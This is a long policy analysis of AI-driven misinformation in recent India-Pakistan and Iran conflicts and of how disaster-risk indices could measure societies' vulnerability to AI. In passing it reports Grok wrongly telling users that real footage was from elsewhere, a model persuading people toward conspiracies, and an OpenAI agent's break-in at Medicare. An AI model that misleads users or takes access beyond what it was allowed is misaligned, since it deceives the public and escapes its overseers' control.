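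Rumours can also hide a government's restraint. On 7 May 2025, India struck nine sites in Pakistan after a terrorist attack killed 26 people in Kashmir. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), India avoided Pakistani military targets that day and described the strikes as "focused, measured, and non-escalatory". Indian news channels later reported that the navy had attacked Karachi's port and that Indian forces had seized Islamabad. A Pakistani officer who believed these reports would have concluded that India's restraint was over.

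Dealing with false reports also takes time away from the emergency. India's chief of defence staff said that countering fake news took up 15 percent of the military's time during the fighting, according to a press report cited in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026).

Finally, people may ignore a true warning. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how this happened in Iran in June 2025, during an earlier war with Israel. After decades of official lies, some Iranians assumed their government was exaggerating the death toll. They also distrusted Israel's warnings of strikes on civilian areas. AI-generated alerts and forged official messages added to the confusion. But some of the real warnings were vague, or arrived at night during an internet blackout, so we can't tell how many people would have left in time without the fakes.

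### False belief and general distrust

Fakes can make people believe something false, or make them more doubtful of all reports. Suppose someone believes 80 percent of the true reports they see and 30 percent of the false ones. If better fakes raise the second figure to 50 percent, they believe more false reports. If worry about fakes instead lowers both figures by 20 points, they believe fewer false reports but also dismiss more true ones. Distrust could therefore calm a crisis that began with a fabricated atrocity, but lead to deaths if people ignore warnings of a real missile attack.

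Distrust also helps guilty people by letting them call real evidence fake, a benefit that the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the *liar's dividend*. For example, a commander filmed giving an unlawful order could say that somebody had cloned his voice. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which discusses such cases at the International Criminal Court, points out that the claim can be useful even if the judges reject it, presumably because prosecutors must spend time disproving it.

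Audiences can also reject real evidence even when no one has falsely called it fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, uses the term "perceived AI deepfake" for true material that people take to be fake, and argues that the mistake comes partly from their own biases.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as the probability that a viewer gives to a genuine recording being fake. If viewers think half of all recordings of that kind are fake, and they have no other clues, the dividend is 50 percent.

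One proposed remedy is for cameras to attach a digital signature that forgers can't copy. This would remove the dividend for signed recordings but increase it for unsigned ones. Suppose that 50 of 100 recordings are genuine and that cameras sign 45 of those 50. Only 5 of the 55 unsigned recordings are then genuine, so the dividend on those five rises to 91 percent. This would be a serious problem in a war, because witnesses with old or cheap phones would have more trouble being believed than they do now.

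### India and Pakistan in May 2025

Most of the false material in this conflict was not made with AI. The Indian fact-checker BOOM published 101 fact-checks that month, 69 of them about the conflict. BOOM's *Recycled Footage And AI Fueled Operation Sindoor Disinfo* (2025) reports that 64 percent of the 101 concerned old or unrelated material, such as footage from Gaza, while 13 involved AI. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) also found that recycled footage was the most common technique on both sides.

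Some of the AI material nevertheless reached a very large audience. An AI-generated image of a ruined stadium in Rawalpindi got 9.6 million views on the social network X but had no Community Note, a correction written by users. Only 73 of the 437 X posts that Khan and colleagues examined had such a note.

The most consequential rumour, about Karachi's port, did not depend on AI. ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) traces it to posts on X. One said the port was "in ashes" and got 2 million views, and another, which presented footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia as proof, got 2.9 million. At least ten Indian news channels repeated the claim. By comparison, the most popular copy of an AI-altered video, in which a Pakistani military spokesman appeared to admit losing two jets, got about 825,000 views.

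Analysts disagree about how dangerous this was. Wan, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), writes that AI-enabled disinformation "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", possibly a nuclear one, but he doesn't identify any decision that the disinformation changed. A separate SIPRI report, quoted in ThePrint's *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis*, attributes the nuclear danger to the combination of third-party disinformation and strikes on nuclear-related military sites.

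White warns against exaggerating the effect of misinformation on military operations, although he thinks it creates significant risks for future crises. The Stimson Center's study found that India and Pakistan tried to calibrate their escalation and made fewer open nuclear threats than in many earlier crises. India's army chief later said Pakistan raised no nuclear threat in talks between the two militaries, according to The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pakistan nuclear clash* (2026). However, both governments have an interest in appearing to have been in control, and White thinks they improvised much of what they did.

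In a speech, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, quoted praise for his country's air force from a fake British newspaper article. Geo News' *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force* reports that the newspaper never published the article and that it appears to be AI-generated. Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* says only that AI may have made it. Dar used the article to boast about a victory, not to decide on an attack, but the episode shows that a minister's staff can fail to check a flattering story.

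### The war with Iran in 2026

A larger share of the falsehoods that European fact-checkers investigated in this war involved AI. The EU-funded European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) surveys a network of fact-checking organizations every month. The figures below cover all topics and come from EDMO's *Israel-Iran War* (2025), *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) and *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026), and from NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse* (2025).

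| Month | Fact-checks | Involving AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1,502 | 147 | 10% |
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |

The war accounted for 39 percent of the fact-checks in March 2026, its first full month. These shares are a rough guide, because fact-checkers choose what to investigate and a new technique may attract their attention. A high share also doesn't necessarily mean political danger. For example, EDMO thinks the increase in June 2026, after a drop in May, was probably due to AI-generated videos of football fans.

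Estimates of reach are large but crude. Analysts quoted in UNB's *Surge in AI-generated misinformation about Iran war draws concern* estimate that AI-generated and manipulated material received hundreds of millions of views. Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* attributes over 145 million views in less than two weeks to a single campaign, but Cyabra sells services for detecting such campaigns. A view means only that a post appeared on a screen, not that anyone believed it.

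There were also clear cases during the war of people rejecting real evidence. On 28 February, a US strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of the children's graves, some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad called it AI-generated, but investigators confirmed it was real. Alimardani said in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* that such accusations rested on impressions such as the lighting being "too good". Other people claimed that the Israeli prime minister was dead and that real videos of him were AI-generated.

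AI chatbots made some of this worse. EDMO reports that when users asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, about real footage of the damaged school, it said the footage came from Pakistan or Afghanistan. This false answer gave people a reason to dismiss real evidence.

Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch told the Reuters Institute that fakes slow his team's investigations but don't otherwise affect them. A delay of a few days may matter little to a war crimes trial but could matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to retaliate that night.

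### What experiments show about denial, trust and persuasion

*The Liar's Dividend* (2024) is the main test of whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by an invented response from the politician. False claims that the story was misinformation raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did, and worked on people from different parties.

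The claims worked against written reports but mostly failed against video, and they didn't reduce people's general trust in the media. The video result may be out of date, because the experiments came before convincing AI video was widely available. The reaction to the pictures from Minab suggests that visual evidence is now easier to deny, at least for people who want to, but the experiments would have to be repeated to show how much has changed.

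*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The researchers showed a randomly chosen group how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Those readers came to trust the news slightly less, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. Yet their daily visits to its website rose by 2.5 percent in the short term, and five months later they were less likely to have cancelled their subscriptions.

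Fear of fakes can therefore make people value reliable news more. But these readers already had a newspaper they considered fairly reliable. In Tehran in June 2025, many people trusted neither their own government nor the one bombing them, and had no obvious third source.

AI can also change minds by arguing. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models and checked more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 percent. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using larger models mattered less. The models persuaded people mostly by supplying a lot of information, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

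This is strong evidence that conversation with AI can shift political opinions, but weaker evidence that it would do so in a crisis, because the participants had agreed to a conversation and a frightened person scrolling through war footage may never start one. However, the people who asked Grok about Minab did start a conversation, and they got a confident wrong answer even though nobody had set out to persuade them.

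### Was the supply of falsehoods ever the bottleneck?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They answered three claims:

- **AI will produce more misinformation.** There was already far more than anyone could read, and its spread depends on demand from a fairly small group of people, often strong partisans.
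- **AI will make it more convincing.** Old photographs with false captions already work well, and liars could edit images long before AI.
- **AI will tailor it to each person.** Targeted messages often persuade little better than ordinary ones, and they still have to reach an audience.

The India-Pakistan fighting fits the sceptics' argument well. Photographs from other wars were free and abundant, and a sentence about Karachi's port fooled at least ten news channels. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that personalization matters less than training and instructions also supports the argument.

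The data for 2026 are harder to interpret. The share of fact-checks that involved AI doubled between June 2025 and March 2026, but the average number of fact-checks per organization rose only from 48 to 50. We would expect this if AI fakes had replaced recycled photographs without increasing the total amount of misinformation. But we would also expect it if the total had grown tenfold, because a fact-checking organization can publish only as much as its staff can handle.

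The supply of misleading images may be a bottleneck for misinformation when real pictures are scarce. EDMO suggests that AI videos spread so widely in June 2025 partly because Israel had asked people not to share images of the areas Iran had hit. By contrast, EDMO's *The First AI War* describes plenty of authentic pictures from Tehran right after Israel's first strikes, and no recycled ones. AI can produce a picture within minutes of an event that nobody has photographed, while someone who uses old footage has to find a clip that fits.

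The sceptics' case is also mainly about false belief. The liar's dividend requires only that people think fakes are common, even if they don't believe any of them. Simon, Altay and Mercier could be right that AI has changed few people's beliefs about who won a battle, and the next real photograph of a massacre could still convince fewer people.

### AI as a source of corrections

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence of a benefit. The researchers asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their reasons. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's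 claims and judged one misleading and none false.

Boissin and colleagues (2025) confirmed the effect with 955 people and found that it was about as large when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. People seem to be persuaded more by the evidence than by any special faith in machines.

AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. A version without safeguards raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version gave similar results. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, so companies could limit the danger.

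The benefit may be smaller in a crisis than in these experiments. Most popular conspiracy theories are years old, and the evidence against them is in the models' training data. Nobody has such evidence about new claims in the first hours of a war. During the India-Pakistan fighting, Grok took days to confirm or reject some claims, according to ISD, and India took almost a month to admit that it had lost fighter jets. A chatbot can't supply facts that governments are withholding, but it could tell users that a claim is unconfirmed.

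AI fact-checks have also had mixed results outside crises. DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed participants news headlines with a verdict from ChatGPT. It identified 90 percent of the false headlines, but on average its verdicts didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by humans did. Participants believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when it expressed uncertainty about them. Newer models make fewer mistakes on settled questions, but the second result shows that even an honest expression of uncertainty can mislead people who take it as partial confirmation.

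### AI, social media and political division

Much of what went wrong in these wars has causes older than AI. Joyojeet Pal of the University of Michigan told ThePrint that misinformation usually has three drivers: people don't know what is going on, they fear for their lives, and they already dislike the other side. A war that cuts off the internet produces all three without AI.

Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* points out that X pays users according to how many people see their posts, which rewards sensational fakes of every kind. X and Meta also now rely more on their users to correct false posts. These changes happened while AI video was improving, so the rise in EDMO's figures can't show how far AI fakes would have spread under the older rules.

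The effects of political division are even harder to separate from those of AI. The opposition accounts that called the Minab photograph AI-generated already distrusted the Iranian state, which had long dismissed evidence of its violence as foreign fabrication. Without AI, they might have said that the graves were old or that actors had staged the funeral. For people who have already made up their minds, the claim that an image is AI-generated may be as replaceable as the attack on Pleiku was for Bundy.

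AI probably makes more difference to people who haven't made up their minds, such as an official in a neutral country or a family deciding whether to leave a city. Ten years ago, a clear video from several angles would have convinced many of them. The evidence from both wars is mostly about what people posted, and a disproportionate share of posts come from people who had already chosen a side.

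## Using disaster indices to measure vulnerability to AI

Counts of posts and fact-checks show what people see during a crisis, but not how well their society would cope with one. Disaster researchers use composite indices to measure coping ability and other conditions that exist before a crisis, and two research teams have begun to adapt the method to AI. Such an index could help governments find weak points before a shock. It can't settle whether AI does more harm by adding triggers or by eroding resilience, because its makers decide how much weight each one gets.

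### Building a score

The makers of an index choose indicators (such as the number of doctors per person), rescale them to a common range, weight them and combine them. Germanwatch's *Climate Risk Index Methodology 2026* (2025), the manual for an index of losses from extreme weather, lists seven steps, which also include defining the concept first and testing how much the results depend on the makers' choices.

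A common way to rescale an indicator x to a range of 0 to 10 is:

score = 10 × (x − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that firms in the safest country suffer 20 cyberattacks a year per 1,000 firms and those in the worst-hit country suffer 120. On a scale from 0 for the safest country to 10 for the worst-hit, a country with 40 attacks scores 2. If its attacks double to 80, its score triples to 6. A rescaled score shows where a country stands between the two extremes, but not how many times more attacks it suffers than another.

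The makers of an index can combine scores with an ordinary average or with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root. Scores of 9, 1 and 5 have an ordinary average of 5 but a geometric mean of about 3.6. An ordinary average allows a good score in one area to fully offset a bad one elsewhere. The geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, which suits the idea that a disaster needs both a hazard and a society it can harm.

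### INFORM, the WorldRiskIndex and SoVI

The European Commission, UN agencies and aid organizations produce the INFORM Risk Index to identify countries at risk of humanitarian crises. The Joint Research Centre's *INFORM Risk Methodology*, from the Commission's science service, gives the formula:

risk = (hazard and exposure × vulnerability × lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)

The cube root only brings the result back to the 0 to 10 scale and doesn't change the order of countries. Hazard and exposure covers natural hazards, epidemics and armed conflict, and the number of people each could reach. Vulnerability covers poverty, inequality, dependence on aid, and groups such as refugees and young children. Lack of coping capacity covers institutions, including corruption and disaster planning, and infrastructure, including roads, clean water, healthcare and communications. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek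 counted 74 indicators for 191 countries in *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index* (2024).

The WorldRiskIndex covers only natural hazards and the effects of climate change. The WorldRiskReport, which a German alliance of aid organizations publishes with Ruhr University Bochum, calculates it as:

risk = (exposure × vulnerability)^(1/2)

Exposure covers earthquakes, tsunamis, floods, cyclones, droughts and sea level rise. Vulnerability combines susceptibility, lack of coping capacity and lack of adaptive capacity. Each score runs from 0 to 100. For example, an exposure of 50 and a vulnerability of 32 give a risk of 40. The current version uses 100 indicators and covers all 193 UN member states.

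The WorldRiskIndex formula changed in 2022. The older version, on the University of Stuttgart's *WorldRiskIndex* page, multiplied exposure by the ordinary average of the three parts of vulnerability. Because the current formula takes a square root, halving exposure now lowers a country's score by 29 percent instead of 50 percent.

Susan Cutter's Social Vulnerability Index, or SoVI, leaves hazards out altogether. Cutter, Boruff and Shirley (2003), in *Social Vulnerability to Environmental Hazards*, started with 42 social and economic variables for US counties in 1990. They used principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of variables that rise and fall together, to reduce these to 11 factors, which retained about 76 percent of the variation. They then added the factors:

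SoVI = F1 + F2 + … + F11

To calculate the Social Vulnerability Index (SoVI), analysts reverse the sign of a factor, such as wealth, if a higher value means less vulnerability. The current version uses 29 variables, according to the University of South Carolina's *Changes in SoVI®*.

SoVI's factors depend on patterns across all the counties in the data, so adding or removing some counties can change another county's score even when nothing in that county has changed. *Reproduction of Spielman et al.’s 2020 Evaluation of the Social Vulnerability Index* describes tests that Spielman and colleagues developed to check how consistent the index is.

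A county also gets the same SoVI score for every hazard. Notes from a meeting on tsunami preparedness (National Weather Service, 2022) criticize the US National Risk Index for multiplying expected losses by such a score. The objection applies even more strongly to AI. Poverty may make a county more vulnerable to a pandemic, but it is weak evidence of whether the county's water company could operate without its software.

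None of the three indices separates triggers from vulnerability as this question requires. INFORM combines hazard with exposure, and the WorldRiskIndex's exposure score also depends on how severe the local hazards are. If hospitals all bought the same AI system and a cyberattack could therefore reach more of them, exposure would rise without any increase in triggers, but INFORM would count the change as hazard.

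### What the weights decide

Suppose a country has INFORM scores of 6 for hazard and exposure, 4 for vulnerability and 5 for lack of coping capacity. Its risk score is the cube root of their product, 120, which is 4.93. If AI raises the hazard and exposure score by a quarter, to 7.5, the product rises to 150 and the risk score to 5.31. The risk score rises by the same amount if AI instead raises the vulnerability score by a quarter, to 5.

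The two results are the same because INFORM's makers gave the dimensions equal weight, not because anyone found the effects to be equal. If they had given vulnerability half the weight and the other two dimensions a quarter each, the country's score would start at 4.68. The same rise in hazard would take it to 4.95, and the same rise in vulnerability would take it to 5.23.

Weighting dimensions equally can still favour one side if that side has more of them. INFORM has two dimensions for society and one for hazards. If AI raised both social scores by a quarter, the country's risk would rise to 5.72, about twice the increase from raising the hazard score alone by a quarter. The WorldRiskIndex puts all of society's weaknesses in one dimension, so a rise of a quarter on either side has the same effect. The choice of index can therefore make erosion look twice as important as triggers or equally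 important.

Rescaling also means that equal percentage changes in two INFORM scores needn't represent equal changes in danger. If risk is the product of trigger rate and escalation probability, doubling either one doubles the risk, but doubling the number of attacks may triple a rescaled score or barely change it.

Lagüera González and Smallenbroek tested how much INFORM's results depend on its design. They ran 5,000 simulations in which they varied the treatment of missing data, a detail of the averaging, and the weights, by up to 25 percent in either direction. Each country's most common risk class across the simulations matched its official one for all but 17 of the 191 countries. The scores of nine countries, including Ukraine, Lebanon and Japan, varied by more than one point.

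This is good evidence that small changes in the weights have little effect on how countries are sorted. But the three main weights stayed between 25 and 41 percent, so the test didn't cover weightings that count one dimension several times as much as another. A stable list also wouldn't show that the weights were right. Countries with poor hospitals tend to have weak governments and high poverty too, so many different formulas would put them near the top.

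Larger differences in index design can greatly change a country's ranking. The Philippines has the highest risk in the 2026 WorldRiskIndex, with a score of 46.69, according to Xinhua's *Philippines tops global disaster-risk ranking* (2026). BusinessWorld's *Philippines lands 46th in crisis preparedness rankings* (2026) reports that it is only 46th in INFORM, with 5.3 out of 10. Earthquakes and cyclones dominate the WorldRiskIndex, while INFORM also counts conflict. INFORM's 2024 edition also rated the country's coping capacity as fairly good.

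The separate scores are often more useful than the total. The Joint Research Centre's *Results and data* page reports that coping capacity improved worldwide between the 2016 and 2025 editions of INFORM, but growing exposure and vulnerability outweighed the improvement. It names conflict, displacement and COVID-19 as important causes. A government could track AI's effects through the separate scores in the same way, though it would still have to distinguish them from the effects of everything else that happened in the same years.

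### Do high scores go with high losses?

If an index measures risk well, countries with high scores should suffer more deaths and damage over time. *Global patterns of disaster and climate risk* (Garschagen, Doshi and colleagues, 2021) compared several indices, including Germanwatch's Climate Risk Index, which ranks countries by their past deaths and economic losses. The table shows how closely the other indices' scores match that ranking. A correlation of 1 means that both put countries in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

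| Score | WorldRiskIndex | INFORM |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Exposure to natural hazards | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Vulnerability | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Lack of coping capacity | 0.04 | −0.04 |

Exposure was somewhat related to past losses, especially in INFORM, but vulnerability and coping capacity were almost unrelated to them. INFORM may have done better partly because it counts the number of people exposed as well as their share of the population, and large countries tend to have large losses.

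This comparison is a weak test of the WorldRiskIndex, although the figures look damning. The loss index combines deaths with money, and disasters kill more people in poor countries but destroy more valuable property in rich ones, so the two partly cancel out. The losses also cover only 1999 to 2018, and a country might have gone through those 20 years without the severe cyclone it should expect once a century. The WorldRiskIndex has also changed since the comparison, which used an edition with 27 indicators. A fairer test would compare deaths among people who faced events of similar strength.

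The WorldRiskIndex, INFORM and a third index, ND-GAIN, put countries in almost the same order for lack of coping capacity, with a correlation of 0.92 for every pair, but for exposure the correlations ranged from only 0.28 to 0.44. Researchers can therefore measure coping capacity consistently, but all three indices could still fail to measure whatever determines how many people die.

Researchers can check natural disaster indices against decades of deaths and damage, but AI has not yet caused enough disasters to check an AI index this way. They could still test an AI index on ordinary power cuts, software failures and disease outbreaks, because coping with these depends on many of the same services as coping with an AI disaster.

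### Adding AI to the list of hazards

The simplest approach would be to add AI to INFORM's hazards and keep its other dimensions. INFORM's developers did something similar when they built a component for epidemics. The Joint Research Centre's *Incorporating epidemics risk in the INFORM Global Risk Index* describes that work and points out that the same modular approach could work for hazards that INFORM doesn't include.

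However, a new component might have little influence on the total. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek found that INFORM's figures for coastal floods, earthquakes and cyclones were almost unrelated to countries' overall scores. These hazards occur in different places, so averaging them hides each one. Japan's natural hazard score was 8.3 out of 10, the highest in the world, yet its overall risk score was only 2.3. Averaging could hide a rapidly growing AI hazard in the same way.

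The other two dimensions would also need new indicators. INFORM treats a large number of internet users as a sign of good coping capacity, because people can receive warnings and call for help online. In a cyberattack, however, widespread dependence on the internet may be a weakness.

### A framework built for AI

In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) designed indicators specifically for AI. They argue that the harm a model does depends on the society that uses it as well as on the model's capabilities, so companies and governments should assess both. For example, a company might set stricter safeguards in a country with weak cyber defences.

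The framework has three pillars: vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Gandhi and colleagues worked out example indicators for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks:

- For vulnerability to cyberattacks, they suggest measuring reliance on digital services and the number and severity of past attacks. For biological attacks, they suggest population health, hospital capacity, crowding, and the presence of terrorist groups and weapons materials.
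- For coping capacity, their cyber indicators include incident response teams, the number of security professionals and how widely people install software patches. The biological ones include emergency plans, disease surveillance, stockpiles of medicines and training for medics.
- For adaptive capacity, they look at the supply of future security staff, standards for secure software, long-term health planning and whether suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA.

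Some of these indicators measure triggers. More terrorist groups with access to weapons materials would probably mean more attacks, but wouldn't make any given attack harder to contain. DNA screening likewise prevents some attacks. A government could still use the framework to lower its total risk, but a researcher comparing AI's effects on triggers and resilience would have to re-sort the indicators into those two categories.

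Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data. They found that Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. About 30.5 percent of businesses with ten or more employees had experienced cyberattacks, compared with 19.5 percent across the OECD. Australia was in the top tier of an international cybersecurity index, yet only 15 percent of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. It ranked second in the world for disease surveillance but did not require companies to screen synthetic DNA before selling it.

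Gandhi and colleagues did not combine these figures into one score. Their main difficulty was that they had no baseline, neither a definition of adequate resilience nor comparable figures for other countries. Without either, nobody can say whether 2.5 hospital beds are too few for an engineered pandemic. Many of their sources were rankings, which show that Australia does better than most countries but not whether it does well enough.

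Some of the indicators were also poor proxies. The trial used Australia's 1.8 million developers on GitHub, a code-sharing website, to represent the number of cybersecurity professionals, though most developers are not security specialists. Gandhi and colleagues describe their choice of indicators as provisional.

The OpenAI agent's break-in at Medicare was an unplanned test of the framework. In the trial, Gandhi and colleagues had found no documented government use of databases of AI incidents, and thought this could mean that officials had no systematic view of AI failures. The government's review of the break-in later found a similar weakness. They had also recorded the country's round-the-clock response centre for cyber incidents, which might have suggested that it was well prepared. In this case the gap in the evidence was more informative than the country's top-tier ranking, but one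 case can't validate a framework.

The framework leaves out loss of control over AI. Gandhi and colleagues considered including it but decided that researchers had not yet defined it well enough to assess a society's capacity to deal with it. An index built on the current version would therefore omit the danger that people who hold the trigger view fear most.

### Companies that deploy AI agents

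Australia's government could not have limited what OpenAI's agent was allowed to do, or reviewed the agent's records. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (August 2026), Simons, Saeri and colleagues adapted the framework to companies that supply AI agents. They kept the three pillars but changed the question from how resilient a society is to how a company's decisions affect that society's resilience.

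Four of the 16 indicators concern vulnerability, such as how widely a company's agents are used and how much they may do without human approval. Four concern coping capacity, including ways to stop an agent quickly, records of its actions and procedures for repairing harm. The other eight concern adaptive capacity, such as outside testing, public reporting of incidents and tools for cyber defence.

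To illustrate, Simons and colleagues applied these indicators to 21 public Microsoft documents. They searched for 306 keywords and kept 142 passages that matched an indicator. The documents best covered the indicators that suited Microsoft's products, such as security software and identity controls for agents. They contained less about firm limits set in advance, duties to shut agents down in an emergency and compensation for people harmed by agents. They also described plans to give agents more autonomy, moving them from assistants to "digital workers".

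These results cover only what Microsoft discloses, which may differ from what it does. A company could have an excellent emergency procedure that it keeps private, or publish one that its staff never follow. If regulators used the indicators to compare companies, companies could respond by publishing more documents without becoming safer. Simons and colleagues propose checking whether companies that cover more of the indicators have fewer or less severe incidents. That check would need reliable incident reports, because otherwise companies that concealed their failures would look safest.

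The two versions of the framework connect when a company's products are widely used. If half of a country's hospitals depend on AI agents from one supplier, the supplier's ability to stop a faulty agent becomes part of the country's coping capacity.

### Measuring decision time

Neither version of the framework includes the time leaders have to decide in a crisis. The best measure would compare the time available with the time needed to check a report. In Barrett and colleagues' model of false alarms, the share of alarms that operators fail to resolve in time is e^(−w/y), where w is the time available and y is the average time needed to resolve one. The same formula could be a rough indicator for slower decisions.

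Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff need three hours on average to trace an intelligence claim to its source, and that commanders usually act after six. Under the formula, 14 percent of claims would still be unchecked when commanders act. If AI planning tools lead commanders to act after three hours, the share rises to 37 percent. If AI also halves the time staff need to check a claim, the share returns to 14 percent. The result is a probability, so a researcher could use it in a product model without rescaling it.

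Armed forces could collect the data in timed exercises by inserting a false report among routine ones and recording whether anyone catches it before commanders act. They could also record what share of urgent reports receive a second check, and how long officials take to reach their counterparts in a rival country by hotline. Repeating an exercise without the AI tools would show whether they helped.

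The WorldRiskReport for 2026 describes a similar problem with cyclones, which increasingly strengthen just off the coast, leaving less time to warn people. Whether this is dangerous depends on how long an evacuation takes. Forecasters can observe storms, but governments keep military procedures secret, so an outside index would have to rely on weaker public evidence, such as missile flight times, hotline agreements and official rules for checking warnings. Governments could measure the rest privately and share some results with rivals, who would also benefit from knowing that a false alarm was unlikely to start a war.

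Decision time also varies with the opponent. How long Indian leaders have to decide depends on Pakistan's weapons and software as well as India's, so a single score for India would have to average over Pakistan, China and every other possible opponent.

### Measuring information quality

An index of information quality needs both the share of true reports that people believe and the share of false reports that they believe. Suppose people in one country believe 80 percent of true reports and 30 percent of false ones, while people in another believe 55 percent and 5 percent. An index that used only the difference between the two shares would give both countries 50 points, even though people in the second would dismiss almost half of all true warnings.

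Researchers could estimate both figures by showing random samples of people a mixture of true and false reports every few months. They should use two sets of false reports, one that stays the same and one with the newest fakes. Worse results on the unchanged set would mean that people's judgement had declined, while worse results only on the new set would mean that the fakes had improved. A survey can't reproduce the fear and confusion of a war, so the results would be most useful for tracking changes over time.

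Other indicators could measure what institutions do:

| Indicator | How to collect it |
|---|---|
| Share of people who receive an official alert within ten minutes | Test alerts |
| Share who say they would follow it, and share who do | Surveys and evacuation drills |
| Hours until major broadcasters correct a false report | Reviews after each crisis |
| Share of emergency messages whose origin people can verify | Technical checks |
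| Share of people with a second source if one platform fails | Surveys |

The last indicator matters because public information now often depends on foreign companies. Gandhi and colleagues point out that Facebook blocked news in Australia for eight days in 2021, which disrupted public health messages during the pandemic. Yet Australia scored 100 percent for risk communication on the health security index used in their trial.

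### When many countries fail together

A catastrophe that killed 800 million people would almost certainly involve many countries at once, and country scores are a poor measure of that danger. Suppose ten countries each have a 1 percent chance per year of losing their power grid. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 1 in a hundred billion billion. If they all run the same control software, and the only possible cause of failure is a flaw in it that shuts down all ten grids, the chance is 1 in 100. Each country's own risk is the same in both cases, so the average of their scores would also be the same.

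A small version of such a failure happened in July 2024, when a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers around the world. Gandhi and colleagues report that the outage affected banks, airlines, police and media in Australia, where losses exceeded a billion Australian dollars. Better preparation might have shortened the disruption, but a score for Australia alone could not have shown that many other countries would be dealing with the same fault at the same time.

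An index could include the chance that two randomly chosen hospitals, in any country, depend on the same AI supplier. To calculate it, researchers would square each supplier's market share and add the results. With three suppliers that hold 60, 30 and 10 percent, the chance is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 46 percent. A rise in this figure would be a sign of a shared weakness, even if every hospital seemed well run.

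Relative scores can also hide a rise in risk that affects every country. The WorldRiskReport explains that its risk classes compare countries with one another, even if the absolute level of risk changes worldwide. If AI made every country more fragile by the same amount, their order would not change. INFORM handles this better because it sets the limits of each scale from ten years of data, so scores can rise everywhere. But it gives any value beyond those limits the maximum score, so a shock ten times worse than anything in the past decade would count the same as one that just reached the limit.

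### Rich countries and nuclear powers

In the 2024 edition of INFORM, the Central African Republic had the highest score, 8.7, while Sweden and South Korea each scored 1.9. This ranking may be roughly right for an engineered pandemic, since doctors, clean water and working institutions would help against almost any disease. But Sweden may have much more to lose than the Central African Republic in a cyberattack on software that runs hospitals and payments. Australia, where 97 percent of people use the internet, also had a low score, 2.4.

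Greater exposure doesn't necessarily mean a worse outcome. Rich countries have more engineers to repair systems and more money to replace them. Poor countries could also suffer from a failure that began elsewhere, such as a shipping breakdown that raised the price of imported food. An index would need a separate score for each danger, because a single "AI risk" ranking would average threats for which countries rank differently.

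INFORM estimates the risk to a country's own people, so it is the wrong measure for a nuclear crisis, where the danger to the world depends partly on how well that country's leaders check a warning before they respond. Britain and France have nuclear weapons but score only 2.1 and 2.4 on INFORM. Even a perfect health system could not prevent a mistaken launch or contain the war that followed.

### Yearly data and monthly change

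Lagüera González and Smallenbroek consider INFORM's data recent by the usual standards, because more than half of it described the previous three years. But three years is a long time in AI, where competitors may match even a restricted hacking model within a year. The health security scores in the Australian trial date from 2021, before most people had used an AI chatbot.

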